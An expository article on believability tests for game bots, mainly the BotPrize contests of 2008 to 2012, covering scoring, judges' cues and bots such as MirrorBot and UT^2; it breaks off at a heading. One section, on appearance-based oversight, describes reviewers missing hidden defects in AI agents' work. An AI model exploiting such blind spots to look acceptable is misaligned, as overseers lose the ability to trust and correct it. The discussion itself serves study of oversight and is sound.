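# Believability tests for game bots and what they show about judging agent behavior

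## What a believability test is

A believability test is an experiment in which people play against or watch video game characters and judge whether a human controls them. Game researchers have run such tests since about 2000, mostly with shooting and platform games. Most of the tests concern bots, which are programs that play in place of a human player. Non-player characters (NPCs) are a wider class that includes every character the game's software controls. For example, a shopkeeper who repeats two lines of dialogue is an NPC but not a bot, because no human player would have that role.

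Game makers have commercial reasons to want human-like bots. A bot that plays at a superhuman level frustrates its opponents, and a bot with fixed habits lets them keep exploiting the same weakness, where a person would notice and change tactics. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, attributed both faults to the bot not appearing human. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Believability*, add reasons why players might prefer human opponents. Players expect humans to be less predictable and like their company, and a human can be disappointed at losing. The evidence that human-like characters improve a game is limited. Hingston cites his own experiment, in which players found bots trained on recordings of human play more fun than scripted ones, but Togelius and colleagues saw no clear evidence for the general claim. Some games work better with plainly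 mechanical creatures, such as those in *Super Mario Bros* that walk along a platform at constant speed and turn round at the end.

### From the imitation game to a test for bots

These tests are modeled on the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) sought to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

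Turing had already proposed an imitation game played through chess in a 1948 report, which *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines. In it, a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand. The player sees only the moves and has to tell which opponent is which. Turing thought this might be quite difficult, and said he had tried something like it.

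Hingston adapted the imitation game to a modern video game. A person plays with another entity and tries to tell, "solely from the conduct of the game", whether it is a human player or a bot. If the person can't tell, the bot passes. Hingston ran the test as a contest, the BotPrize, using a first-person shooter, a game in which each player sees a three-dimensional world through a character's eyes and tries to shoot the others. Three parties play together. The judge decides which players are human, the bot is meant to pass for one, and the confederate is a human with whom the judge can compare the bot.

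Hingston's test differs from Turing's in several ways. In Turing's test, the woman tries to help the interrogator, whereas Hingston's confederate is indifferent to the judging and just wants to win. Playing a shooter is also a much narrower task than holding a conversation. The bot receives messages about positions and events, while human players see and hear the game.

Hingston did not claim that a bot that passed his test would be intelligent, though some people would take success in Turing's own test as evidence of intelligence. Hingston's test measures the ability to appear human, and intelligence is one possible way to do that. ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. More generally, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that human behavior and intelligent behavior only partly overlap, since people do unintelligent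 things and machines do sums faster than any human. A machine imitating a person may therefore have to hide its abilities. One of Turing's sample answers comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and gets an addition wrong.

### Two kinds of believability

Togelius and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "believable" in this field. Player believability is an observer's belief that a human is controlling the character. Character believability is an observer's belief that the character itself is a living being, or their willingness to pretend it is, as with a cartoon or a film.

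Someone who judges player believability knows that Mario is a drawing and has to decide whether a person is controlling him, so the quality of the animation hardly matters. Character believability is different, because a character can be believable even to someone who knows that software controls it. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (Even, Bosser and Buche, 2021) lists a 2004 test with a simulated bar in which the judges knew what controlled each figure. That knowledge would have made a player believability test pointless. Hingston's test and most of the others in the paper's list measure player believability.

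### Human, intelligent, or trying to do something

A judge watching a character may be deciding whether it is human, whether it is intelligent, or what it is trying to do. A cue, meaning a feature of behavior that the judge treats as a sign, can affect each judgment differently. For example, perfect aim suggests that the character is skilled, but also that it is a machine.

Researchers can ask about intelligence separately from believability. In *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025), participants watched short silent videos of an NPC that looked like a soldier or a civilian and behaved aggressively or not, then rated how intelligent and how believable it seemed. Turing held that impressions of intelligence depend partly on the observer. Temtsin and Bartneck quote his remark from the 1948 report that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behavior we can explain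 and predict.

A character's intent is the goal that explains its behavior and predicts what it would do if circumstances changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for which outcomes of an action the agent intended. An outcome was intended if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent once it, too, was certain to produce that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. A bystander who sees one fire cannot tell which outcome Bob intended, because that depends on what he would do in situations that did not arise.

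In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the situation a language model faced as it moved through a small grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Anyone who had seen only the locked-door runs would have concluded that the model took the key just to open the door, and would have missed its tendency to pick up keys it didn't need.

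Arghal and colleagues note that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behavior, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and that the observer can redesign the environment to test it. A judge in a believability test who watches a single recording can't change the environment. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that never reaches a goal may have that goal but lack the ability to reach it.

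### How the tests differ

Even and colleagues compared the published tests, first in *Analysis of the Protocols Used to Assess Virtual Players* and then in the 2021 article. They found seven features that vary so much between tests that results from one do not carry over to another. A few entries from their comparison show how much the tests differ.

| Game (year of report) | Judge's role | What the judge saw | Duration | Judges | Form of question |
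|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quake II* (2001) | Watched | Video from the candidate's view | 3 minutes | 8 | Human or not, plus a 1–10 rating |
| Simulated bar (2004) | Watched | Whole scene | As long as needed | 13 | Comparison, plus a 1–5 rating |
| *Quake II* (2006) | Watched | Video through a player's eyes | 20 seconds | 20 | 1–5 rating |
| *Unreal Tournament 2004* (2009) | Played | The game itself | 10 minutes | 5 | 1–5 rating |
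| *Infinite Mario Bros* (2013) | Watched | Two videos of the whole scene | 1 minute | 73 | Comparison |

How much a bot must imitate depends on the game. Togelius and colleagues point out that a chess player passes only a few bits of information to the game each turn, while a player in a shooter moves the mouse continuously and presses several keys a second, which gives a bot more chances to seem unlike a human. Conversation also adds to what a bot must imitate. They consider a believable bot far harder to build for *Diplomacy*, a strategy game built around negotiation between players, than for *Civilization*, even though *Diplomacy* offers fewer possible actions.

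The judge's role is the most disputed choice. In first-person assessment, the judge plays in the same game and can set traps or try odd moves to see how the other player reacts. In third-person assessment, the judge only watches, usually a recording. Togelius and colleagues prefer third-person assessment because some games have room for only one player, and because a player's own excitement and effort affect the judgment. As a warning, they cite Garry Kasparov, who lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then complained that it had played in a suspiciously human-like way. Even and colleagues worry that judging from inside a game changes how everyone plays it, and they later ran experiments on this. But a judge who only watches can't test the other player's reactions. This is a real drawback if intent shows itself when circumstances change, because a recording shows only the circumstances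 that happened to occur.

When judges watch the game, the test's designers must also choose a viewpoint. The camera can show what the candidate (the player whose humanness is in question) sees, what a confederate sees, or the whole scene. Even and colleagues found that the confederate's view was the most common, and they suggest trying a camera that follows the candidate from outside. Viewing time also matters, because opponents in a shooter often appear for only a few seconds at a time, and judges who have seen too little may answer at random.

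The number of judges affects how reliable a score is. On a panel of five, one changed vote moves the result by 20 percentage points. The judges' experience affects what their votes mean, since practiced players know the rules and how game software typically behaves. Even and colleagues recommend training novices before they take part. Untrained judges may be too confused to judge, and an untrained confederate fumbling with the controls can look like a weak bot.

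Believability tests also differ in the question they ask. Judges may answer yes or no, rate a player on a scale, or compare two players, and the resulting percentages look alike but measure different things. In a test from *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), people chose the more human-like of two videos, both of which might show trained agents. Human players won 74% of their comparisons and the best agent won 71%. This ranks the agent close to the humans, but it does not mean that 71% of the judges believed a human was playing.

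### Humanness score and discrimination

Two measures make the yes-or-no tests easier to compare. The humanness score is the share of judgments on a player that call it human:

humanness score = "human" votes ÷ all votes on that player

Discrimination is how much more often judges call humans human than they call bots human:

discrimination = humans' humanness score − bots' humanness score

Hingston used a measure similar to the second measure for ratings. He subtracted each judge's average rating of the bots from their average rating of the humans and treated the difference as that judge's accuracy.

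A bot's humanness score means little without the humans' score for comparison. Suppose 40 judges each meet one human and one bot and vote on each separately. Twenty call the bot human, giving it a score of 50%, and 36 correctly identify the human, for a score of 90%. Discrimination, the difference between the two scores, is 40 points, and 20 of the judges' 24 "bot" verdicts are correct. The judges plainly see a difference, although the bot's 50% alone could suggest they were guessing.

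If the bot stays at 50% but only 20 judges call the human human, discrimination is zero. Half the "bot" verdicts and half the "human" verdicts are wrong, so the judges would have done as well by guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar result from a Finnish Turing test with a language model, in which 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

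The two scores can move independently only if judges are free to call both players human, or neither, as Hingston's were. In a forced choice between one human and one bot, the two scores always add up to 100%, so a bot at 50% always means zero discrimination. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a forced-choice test with five-minute text conversations. Judges picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a particular persona, as the human 73% of the time. The real people it competed with therefore scored 27%, and discrimination was minus 46 points, which means the judges did see a difference but usually mistook the model for the human.

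Zero discrimination may mean that the bot imitates people very well, or that the judges are inattentive or have too little to go on. Jones and Bergen checked for the second problem by including ELIZA, which any alert judge ought to catch. It scored 23%, a discrimination of 54 points, so these judges could tell a person from a crude program.

### Appearance-based oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as using software or playing a game. Appearance-based oversight means approving, correcting or trusting such an agent according to how its behavior looks to a reviewer.

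People commonly judge agents by how their work looks, which can mislead them. Research on human oversight treats reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people also missed small but consequential errors when they could read a list of the agent's steps.

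Reviewers like these have to infer a hidden fact from behavior, much as a judge in a believability test does. Whether a player is human is a simpler fact than what an agent intends, and skill at judging one may not carry over to the other. The experimenter in a game test knows who controlled each character and can count how often the judges were wrong, whereas supervisors of AI agents seldom have a known answer to check judgments against.

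## BotPrize 2008: expert judges play against bots and people

Hingston held the first BotPrize contest in Perth, Australia, in December 2008, during a conference on computational intelligence and games. The game studio 2K Australia offered A$7,000 to anyone whose bot passed his test, or A$2,000 for the most human-like bot if none did. Five teams from Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Singapore and the United States brought bots to the final.

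### How the games ran

The contest used the "deathmatch" mode of *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a first-person shooter. Each player tries to kill the others as often as possible before time runs out, and a killed character comes back to life after a short delay. In each of five rounds, each of the five judges played one game with one confederate and one bot. Over the 25 games, every judge met all five confederates and all five bots.

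In each round, the organizers started the game servers and connected a bot to each one. The confederates joined next, and then the judges. The three players on each server fought for ten minutes, and then the judge rated both opponents and wrote down any observations. The judges sat in a different room from the confederates and knew that one opponent in every game was a human and the other was a bot.

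The confederates were male computer science students aged 18 to 25 who described themselves as moderately skilled. Hingston told them to play as they normally would, and they competed for $150 and a trophy. He announced these details in advance, so the bots' makers knew what kind of player to imitate.

The judges were Penny Sweetser, a game designer at 2K Australia and former AI researcher; Cam Atkinson, an expert player; Robert Spencer, a games executive; John Wiese, a project manager at a defense contractor; and David Fogel, an AI researcher. All except Fogel were keen and capable players. Hingston considered it a weakness that none of the judges specialized in human behavior.

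He modified the game so that the judges had to rely on behavior alone. Each character got a new random name for each game, such as "player265", and all the characters had the same body. He turned off chat because it would have revealed the bots and made the event a chatbot contest. He also cut weapon damage to 20% of normal so that characters lived longer and the judges had more time to observe them.

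Other changes made the bots learn things that a human player would have to learn. The game normally sends bots hints about good ambush spots and what each weapon is good for. Hingston removed these hints and chose a map the entrants were unlikely to have seen. He kept the network of points that bots use to navigate, because potential entrants told him the contest would be too hard without it.

### The rating scale and the pass mark

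Judges rated each opponent on a five-step scale, from "not very humanlike bot" through fairly, quite and very human-like bot to human. Hingston's paper numbers these labels from 1 to 5 but then gives 4 as the fully human rating. Its appendix lists average ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 for two of the bots, which would be impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so the scores ran from 0 to 4. Hirono and Thawonmas, who built the bot that came second, describe the same 0-to-4 scale in *Implementation of a Human-Like Bot in a First Person Shooter*. Even and colleagues follow the printed labels and describe the fully human rating as a 5.

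To pass, a player needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston defended this high threshold by arguing that judges could call both opponents human, so a real person could in principle get the top rating from every judge.

The scale combined two questions, whether the player was human and how human-like it was. A rating of 3 meant "a very human-like bot", so a judge who gave it still thought the player was a bot. A bot with five such ratings would average 3.0 without having fooled anyone. Spencer ran into this problem, reporting that he knew which opponent was the bot but found it hard to choose a rating.

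### How the bots imitated people

Bots receive exact positions, so they can easily aim better than people, and several teams made their bots play worse on purpose. AMIS, from Charles University in Prague, was first designed to play deathmatch as well as possible. It learned about each weapon through practice but could not learn exactly how far ahead of a moving target to aim, so it missed some shots, especially long ones. Its makers kept this fault because people miss such shots too. They also gave AMIS a small chance of standing still during a fight, which made it easier to hit, and a chance of not jumping when a jump would have helped it dodge.

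Oren Nachman, a student at the University of Western Australia, designed the bot Underdog to compete well against casual players but lose to good ones. It added random pauses when firing that were too short for a person to see but made it less accurate against moving targets. Underdog also played slightly worse against anyone it kept killing.

Hirono and Thawonmas gave their bot, ICE, a random aiming error that grew with distance. They also made it jump when it ran into a wall and sometimes look back when someone shot it from behind, because they thought players would easily spot a bot that did neither. ISC, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, turned by a random amount when hit, as a person might when looking for the attacker. The University of Texas bot learned which weapon did the most damage at each range and how to sidestep to lose as little health as possible.

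### Results

No bot passed. AMIS and ISC each fooled two judges, and ICE fooled one. Three of the five confederates passed.

| Player | Human or bot | Average rating (0–4) | Judges who gave the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | Human | 4.0 | 5 |
| Andrew | Human | 3.8 | 4 |
| Roderick | Human | 3.8 | 4 |
| Keith | Human | 3.0 | 2 |
| Seb | Human | 2.8 | 2 |
| AMIS | Bot | 2.4 | 2 |
| ICE | Bot | 2.2 | 1 |
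| ISC | Bot | 2.0 | 2 |
| U Texas | Bot | 0.8 | 0 |
| Underdog | Bot | 0.4 | 0 |

The confederates received 17 of a possible 25 top ratings, and the bots received 5 of 25. If only a top rating counts as a "human" vote, the humanness scores are 68% for the confederates and 20% for the bots, and discrimination is 48 points.

Every confederate had a higher average rating than every bot, but the lowest-rated human, Seb, was close to the highest-rated bot, AMIS. Seb's five ratings add up to 14 and AMIS's to 12. Hirono and Thawonmas give Seb an average of 2.6, which would make his total 13, probably because Atkinson changed his rating of Seb from 3 to 4.

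Players with more kills did not consistently rank higher or lower for humanness. ISC made more kills than any other player, human or bot, yet ranked eighth of the ten for humanness. Among the confederates, the players with the most and the fewest kills ranked third and fourth. Laird and Duchi had found aiming skill critical in an earlier test with *Quake*, and Hingston suggests that this was because their players differed more in skill.

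### Which cues worked

Hingston sorted the judges' comments into categories and looked at which categories went with correct verdicts. He acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and he left out some unclear comments.

Judges' comments about missing behaviors (such as not dodging), stupid behaviors (such as getting stuck on a wall or in a corner) or low aggression always pointed to a bot. Comments about high aggression, adapting to the opponent or good tactics nearly always pointed to a human. For example, Wiese wrote that Seb learned where he liked to go and beat him there, and Fogel noted that Byron attacked him while he was fighting the other player.

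Most of these cues concern how well a player responds to what is happening. A person who gets stuck in a corner notices and does something else, and a person who keeps meeting the same opponent starts to anticipate them. Aggression is different because a programmer can easily make a bot more aggressive. Hingston suggests that judges read it as a sign of determination and emotional drive, and warns that it may not indicate a human in other kinds of games. The evidence for this cue is also thin, since every comment that mentions aggression by name came from Sweetser, apart from a general remark by Spencer.

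### Which cues misled

Judges made the most mistakes when they relied on predictability, movement that seemed nonhuman, or skill. Wiese doubted that Roderick was human because he "ran in perfect circles around me". Fogel thought Keith fought robotically and Seb seemed automated, and Sweetser found Seb "too fast and perfect". Roderick, Keith and Seb were all human. Sweetser described ISC, a bot, as an "OK human player".

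Odd movement did help judges identify some bots, but many of the correct comments were about Underdog, which kept jumping up and down because of a bug introduced during last-minute tuning. Hingston therefore gives these successes less weight. Other movements were ambiguous. Atkinson noted that both ICE, a bot, and Roderick, a human, ran in straight lines.

Hingston suggests that the judges expected bots to be bad at tasks that need intelligence and extremely good at tasks that need precise timing and calculation. This would explain why they took good tactics as a sign of a human and good aim as a sign of a bot. It would also explain why a missed shot made a player seem human, while choosing the wrong weapon for the situation made it seem like a bot.

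A bot can fool judges with these expectations by making human-looking errors, even if it has none of the abilities they associate with people. Hingston points out in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010) that it is easy to slow a bot down and spoil its aim, whereas the bots of the time were far from being able to adapt to surprises as people do. In his analysis of the 2008 contest, he concludes that bot makers were most successful at confusing judges when they used randomness and deliberate errors.

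The contest did not test how much those errors helped, because the bots differed in many other ways. AMIS and Underdog both had built-in errors, but AMIS came first among the bots and Underdog came last. Atkinson thought ISC hit with every shot from some weapons, yet two judges took it for a human.

Hirono and Thawonmas made a more direct comparison after the contest. Five people from their laboratory watched the contest videos and looked for ways the bots seemed unlike humans. The researchers then changed how ICE collected items, attacked, switched weapons, moved in combat and dealt with several opponents. Sixteen students, all skilled enough not to be killed easily, played against both the old and new versions. The average rating rose from 1.87 to 3.03, a statistically significant difference.

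The new average is higher than Keith's or Seb's in 2008, but it does not show that the bot had reached human level, because the judges were different and the paper reports no ratings of human players from the same experiment. The five changes were also introduced together, so the ratings cannot show how much each one contributed. The judges' spoken comments give some indication, as negative remarks about how ICE attacked fell from nine to one, and those about how it collected items fell from seven to one.

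Some judges in that experiment seem to have taken their own style of play as the human standard. The only remaining complaint about the new version's attacks came from a judge who never used the weapons' special attack mode, which the new version used. Fogel reasoned similarly in 2008 when he beat the Texas bot and concluded that it was not human, since "Any human should beat me." He was right about the bot, but by the same rule he would have misjudged any human who played badly.

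### Setting traps for an opponent

One judge, Wiese, tested his opponents while playing. Hingston reports that Wiese discovered a tactic that worked only on this map and used it to evade the bots. Human opponents figured out what he was doing and found a way to counter it.

Wiese's trick tested whether an opponent could notice a new problem and change its approach. During ordinary play, a bot with a fixed routine can look much like a person with the same habits, but the difference shows when the routine stops working. Someone watching a recording of Wiese's games could have seen this too, but only a judge who was playing could repeat the trick if the first reaction was unclear.

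Active probing can also mislead a judge. Atkinson used a special move to make his character invisible, then wrongly decided that a human opponent was a bot because the opponent kept tracking him. Hingston thinks the modified game probably still showed Atkinson's name above his invisible character, which would have let anyone follow him. A judge needs to know what the other players can see to interpret the result of a probe like this.

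Playing also takes attention away from judging. *AI Evaluation* (2014) favors judges who watch recordings because they do not have to worry about staying alive or scoring points. The weaker weapons in Hingston's contest reduced this problem but did not remove it. Fogel, who described himself as a bad player, wrote after one game that he could not really say that either opponent was human.

A 2026 revival of the contest used both judges who played and judges who watched videos, and neither of its two bots passed. According to BotPrize's *Unity FPS · Human-Like AI Challenge*, both human players scored 100% with the playing judges, but only 77% and 44% with the watchers. The bots scored 50% and 7% with the playing judges and 35% and 21% with the watchers. The gap between the average human and bot scores was about 72 points for playing judges and 33 for watchers. This fits the idea that playing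 helps judges tell bots from people, although two humans and two bots are too few to settle it, and the scores do not show whether the judges set traps.

### How much five judges can prove

The 2008 results are good evidence that the judges could tell humans from bots. The five humans took the top five places, which would happen by chance only once in 252 contests if the ratings had nothing to do with who was human.

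The evidence about any single bot is much weaker. AMIS fooled two of five judges. If the judges are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such judges it would fool runs from about 5% to 85%. Having so few judges also makes the pass mark unreliable. A bot that fooled half of all judges would have a 19% chance of passing by fooling at least four out of five. With five such bots in a final, the chance that at least one would pass is about 65%. On average, 68% of judges recognized the 2008 confederates as human, and a person recognized at that rate would fail about half the time.

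The pairings may also have affected the ratings. Judges met a human confederate and a bot together and sometimes compared them, so a bot's rating could depend on which confederate it appeared with. The schedule did not pair every bot with every confederate exactly once, a flaw that one competitor pointed out afterwards.

The findings about cues are based on even less data, because some categories contained only three or four comments and Spencer wrote almost none. Hingston acknowledged that he had too little data for a rigorous statistical analysis and offered the findings as hypotheses for later tests.

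Hingston repeated the contest in 2009 with two altered weapons. One sent its target to a random place on the map. The other froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds. To exploit this, a player had to realize that the victim was stuck and switch to a normal weapon. The entrants knew that some weapons would change but not how. Hingston reports that human players adapted easily. Each bot fooled one judge, and all the confederates again had higher average ratings than the bots.

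## BotPrize 2010 to 2012: two bots score above the human players

In 2010 Hingston moved the judging into the game. Players voted by shooting one another with a special weapon, and the game server recorded every vote.

### The judging gun

Hingston made the judging gun by altering one of the game's existing weapons. It had two firing modes, one for opponents the shooter thought were bots and one for those the shooter thought were human. A correct vote killed the target at once and earned the shooter 10 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary kill. A wrong vote killed the shooter and cost 10 points. A player could vote on each opponent only once. Both modes looked and sounded the same, so a bystander could not tell which one the shooter had used.

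The new contest had no separate confederates, because every human both played and judged. Judges voted either "human" or "bot" instead of using the confusing five-step scale. The bots also carried the voting gun, but only the humans' votes counted toward the scores. UT^2, a bot from the University of Texas at Austin, received 33 votes from humans and four from other bots. Nine of the humans' 33 votes were "human," which gives its official score of 27.3%, according to figures from its makers, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *Botprize 2010*.

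The 2010 contest had three one-hour sessions of four matches each. Each session included five competing bots, six or seven humans, and one or two of the game's built-in bots.

Hingston also thought bots could learn from the votes, since the server told each bot when a shot from the gun had hit it. He sketched a small population of bots that would count how often players took them for humans. After about five votes, a bot would change its rules at random and mix them with those of the most successful bot so far. The bots would pick up whatever made people vote "human", without any check on why people voted that way.

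### How voting changed the way people played

A correct vote was worth ten ordinary kills, so judging became the quickest way to score. A player whose votes are right with probability *p* gains an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points per vote. This is positive if the player is right more than half the time, although dying also loses the player some time.

Players therefore had good reason to stop fighting and study one another. Schrum and colleagues noticed that human judges liked to watch from rooftops and through sniper scopes. Judges also tried to get a response, for example by shooting and missing, or by running away and waiting. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen point out in *UTˆ2* that such behavior would make little sense in an ordinary deathmatch, because a player earns nothing by standing near an opponent without attacking.

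The rules also gave humans a reason to look like bots. A human died immediately when another player correctly identified them, but if that player mistook them for a bot, the player died instead. Togelius and colleagues report that some judges tried to appear less believable, while other players ignored the judging and concentrated on the fight. Some judges complained that the contest was neither a real game nor a proper experiment.

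Togelius and colleagues also report that one human, who had adopted a strategy for doing well at the judging game, was rated the least human player, below every bot. The published results do not quite match this. In the table in *UTˆ2*, the humans scored from 35.5% to 80.0% and the competing bots from 9.3% to 31.8%. Togelius and colleagues may have had in mind a single session, or a player whom the final table leaves out. Still, the lowest-rated human in the table barely beat the game's built-in bot, which scored 35.4% and was not specially designed for the contest. Only two of the seven human entries reached 50%.

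The more accurate judges tended to seem less human. The most accurate judge of 2010 was right in 78.6% of votes but had the second-lowest humanness score among the humans, and the two humans with the highest humanness scores were the two least accurate judges. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Teams Win the BotPrize* (2012) noticed that in 2012 the ranking of the humans by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by humanness. The groups were small, but the pattern would make sense if careful judges spent more time standing still and watching, which can look odd in a shooter.

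Schrum and colleagues watched recordings of the 2010 matches and could not tell what had prompted many of the judges' votes. They suggested showing judges a video of their own play afterwards and asking what they had been thinking at each vote.

By 2012 the organizers had made the gun harmless. A shot from it now only labeled the opponent "BOT" or "HUMAN" to remind the shooter of the vote, which the shooter could reverse as often as they liked. The games site TechRaptor, which quotes this rule, dates it to 2011. Judges no longer risked anything by approaching strangers and testing them. They became friendlier and signaled to one another by moving about, shooting near someone without hitting them, or firing a weapon that did little harm.

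### MirrorBot: copying the judge

Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian doctoral student working in Brest, France, designed a bot to exploit these friendly encounters. As he explains in *MirrorBot*, the bot picks a player who is facing it and seems to mean no harm. It records that player's actions and replays them mirrored after 100 to 200 milliseconds, so if the player steps to their left, the bot steps to its own right. The short delay makes the copy look like a reaction, since nobody could copy another person instantly. The bot does this for at most about eight seconds, then returns to normal play.

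Polceanu says the method exploits what people assume when someone mirrors them. A judge who steps from side to side and sees a stranger do the same tends to think the stranger noticed, understood the movement as a greeting and chose to answer it. MirrorBot has no representation of a greeting. It copies the judge's movement, and the judge interprets the copy as a reply. In remarks that TechRaptor quotes, Polceanu described the bot as "borrowing" humanness from the player it copies, and said he wanted it to record people during the match instead of relying on a stored library of movements.

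The 2008 judges had treated adapting to an opponent as one of the best signs of a human. MirrorBot seems to adapt, but only when repeating the other player's movements is a suitable reply. Copying can therefore pass the test when a judge makes a signal and waits for an answer. It would not have helped against Wiese's evasive trick in 2008, because his opponents had to do something different from him.

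Outside these encounters, MirrorBot was a fairly conventional bot. It moved around the map using a network of navigation points, and Polceanu adjusted its movement to hide typical signs of this method, such as a brief stop at each point. He also worked on how it aimed and rode elevators.

Mirroring works only when there is another player to mirror, and few opponents in an ordinary match would stand facing the bot without attacking it. Its success in 2012 may therefore not carry over to other conditions. A later test of a mirroring bot in ordinary play addressed this doubt.

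### UT^2: evolved fighting and recorded human movement

UT^2, short for "University of Texas in Unreal Tournament", combines a neural network for fighting with recordings of human movement. Schrum and colleagues organized the 2011 version as a list of eleven behaviors in order of priority. At each step, the program carries out the first behavior on the list whose conditions hold. Getting unstuck comes first, because being stuck looks very bot-like and stops the bot from doing anything else. Collecting valuable items and weapons comes next, followed by voting, watching other players, fighting, chasing and exploring.

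The neural network, a program that turns numbers into decisions through many adjustable connections, controls how the bot moves in a fight. Its inputs include the distance to nearby walls, the positions of opponents and whether an opponent seems to be advancing or retreating. The bot can advance, retreat, sidestep left or right, stand still or head for the nearest item, and it can jump at the same time.

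Schrum and colleagues did not train this network to copy human fighters. They evolved it through repeated trial and selection:

1. They began with a population of very simple networks, each of which fought the game's built-in bots on a small map.
2. They scored each network on damage dealt, damage received and collisions with walls and other parts of the map.
3. They produced new networks by changing the strength of a connection, adding a connection or adding a node, and scored those too.
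4. They selected the next parents from the old and new networks together, then repeated the process.

A network beat another only if it was better on at least one of the three scores and no worse on the others. When neither network beat the other, the procedure preferred the one whose scores were more unusual. This kept networks with different trade-offs in the population, such as one that dealt a lot of damage but also took a lot, and one that dealt and took little.

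Selecting bots only for winning would lead to inhuman play. As Schrum explained in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, a bot that evolves only to eliminate its enemies will move toward perfect aim. The team therefore made the bot's aim worse at long range and during fast movement, and limited what the network could choose. For example, the bot cannot back away when a wall is right behind it, and it cannot stand still when an enemy threatens it at close range. Evolution then finds the best way to fight within these limits. Because people hold grudges, the team also made the bot chase particular opponents even when this was a bad idea.

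After UT^2 won a warm-up contest earlier in 2012, Miikkulainen said that the network the team had evolved to fight well also acted much like a human, so they had not needed to reward similarity to recorded play (UT Austin Computer Science, *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Human*, 2012). But the network evolved under limits that the researchers had chosen using their own knowledge of what people see as human-like, so the result does not show that skill alone would make a bot fight like a person.

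UT^2 explores by replaying paths that people have taken. The researchers recorded players running through each level alone, because movements from a fight would look strange with no enemy present. They cut the recordings wherever a player died or the player's position jumped, and indexed each segment by the nearest navigation points. The bot looks up a nearby segment and follows it. When it gets stuck, it usually tries a scripted move first, such as moving away from a wall, then a recorded path, and finally random moves.

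Schrum and colleagues tested whether the recordings helped by running the bot ten times in each of four conditions. The bot generally spent the least time stuck when it used recordings both to explore and to free itself. But someone has to record human players on every new level.

UT^2 also "pretends to play the judging game", as the team's poster *BotPrize 2012 Champion* puts it. After the 2010 contest, the team added a behavior for watching other players. The bot stays near an opponent it has not yet judged, as long as nobody threatens it, and becomes more likely to vote the longer the opponent ignores it. *UT^2*, the team's 2012 slides, explains that the bot mostly votes according to probabilities, starting from the assumption that half the players are human. It did not need to judge well. In 2010 its votes were right only 45.7% of the time, and the winning bot never voted.

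### The 2012 scores

Both bots passed the 50% required for the contest's main prize, and their makers shared the $7,000. The best score in 2011 was 37.5%, according to New Atlas' *More human than human*.

| Player | Human or bot | Humanness score | "Human" votes / all votes (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | Human | 53.3% | 8 / 15 |
| Human 2 | Human | 52.2% | 12 / 23 |
| MirrorBot | Bot | 52.2% | 12 / 23 |
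| UT^2 | Bot | 51.9% | 14 / 27 |
| ICE-CIG2012 | Bot | 36.0% | 9 / 25 |
| Human 3 | Human | 30.8% | 4 / 13 |
| Human 4 | Human | 26.3% | 5 / 19 |
| NeuroBot | Bot | 26.1% | 6 / 23 |
| GladiatorBot | Bot | 21.7% | 5 / 23 |
| AMISBot | Bot | 16.0% | 4 / 25 |

Schrum and colleagues report that MirrorBot received 23 votes in total and UT^2 received 27, so the number of "human" votes for each can be calculated. The other counts in the table are the smallest whole numbers that produce the published percentages. They are probably right, because their totals, 29 "human" votes out of 70 for the human players and 50 out of 146 for the bots, match the published group averages of 41.4% in Polceanu's paper and 34.2% in New Atlas. The university's press release gave the human average as 40%, and averaging the four players' scores without weighting them by votes gives 40.7%.

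As a group, the humans still scored higher than the bots in 2012, but only by about 7 points, compared with about 28 points in 2010 when the players' scores are averaged in the same way. The bots' average rose from 22% to 34% between the two contests, while the humans' average fell from 50% to 41%. More than two-fifths of the narrowing therefore came from the humans seeming less human, although the players and the rules had also changed.

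The four judges' accuracy in 2012 ranged from 47.8% to 60.9%, compared with 54.8% to 78.6% in 2010. All four did worse than a judge who called every opponent a bot, who would have been correct about two-thirds of the time because each human faced six competing bots and only three other humans. Calling everyone a bot would not show which players seemed human, so discrimination is a better measure here than accuracy.

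### How much about 25 votes can prove

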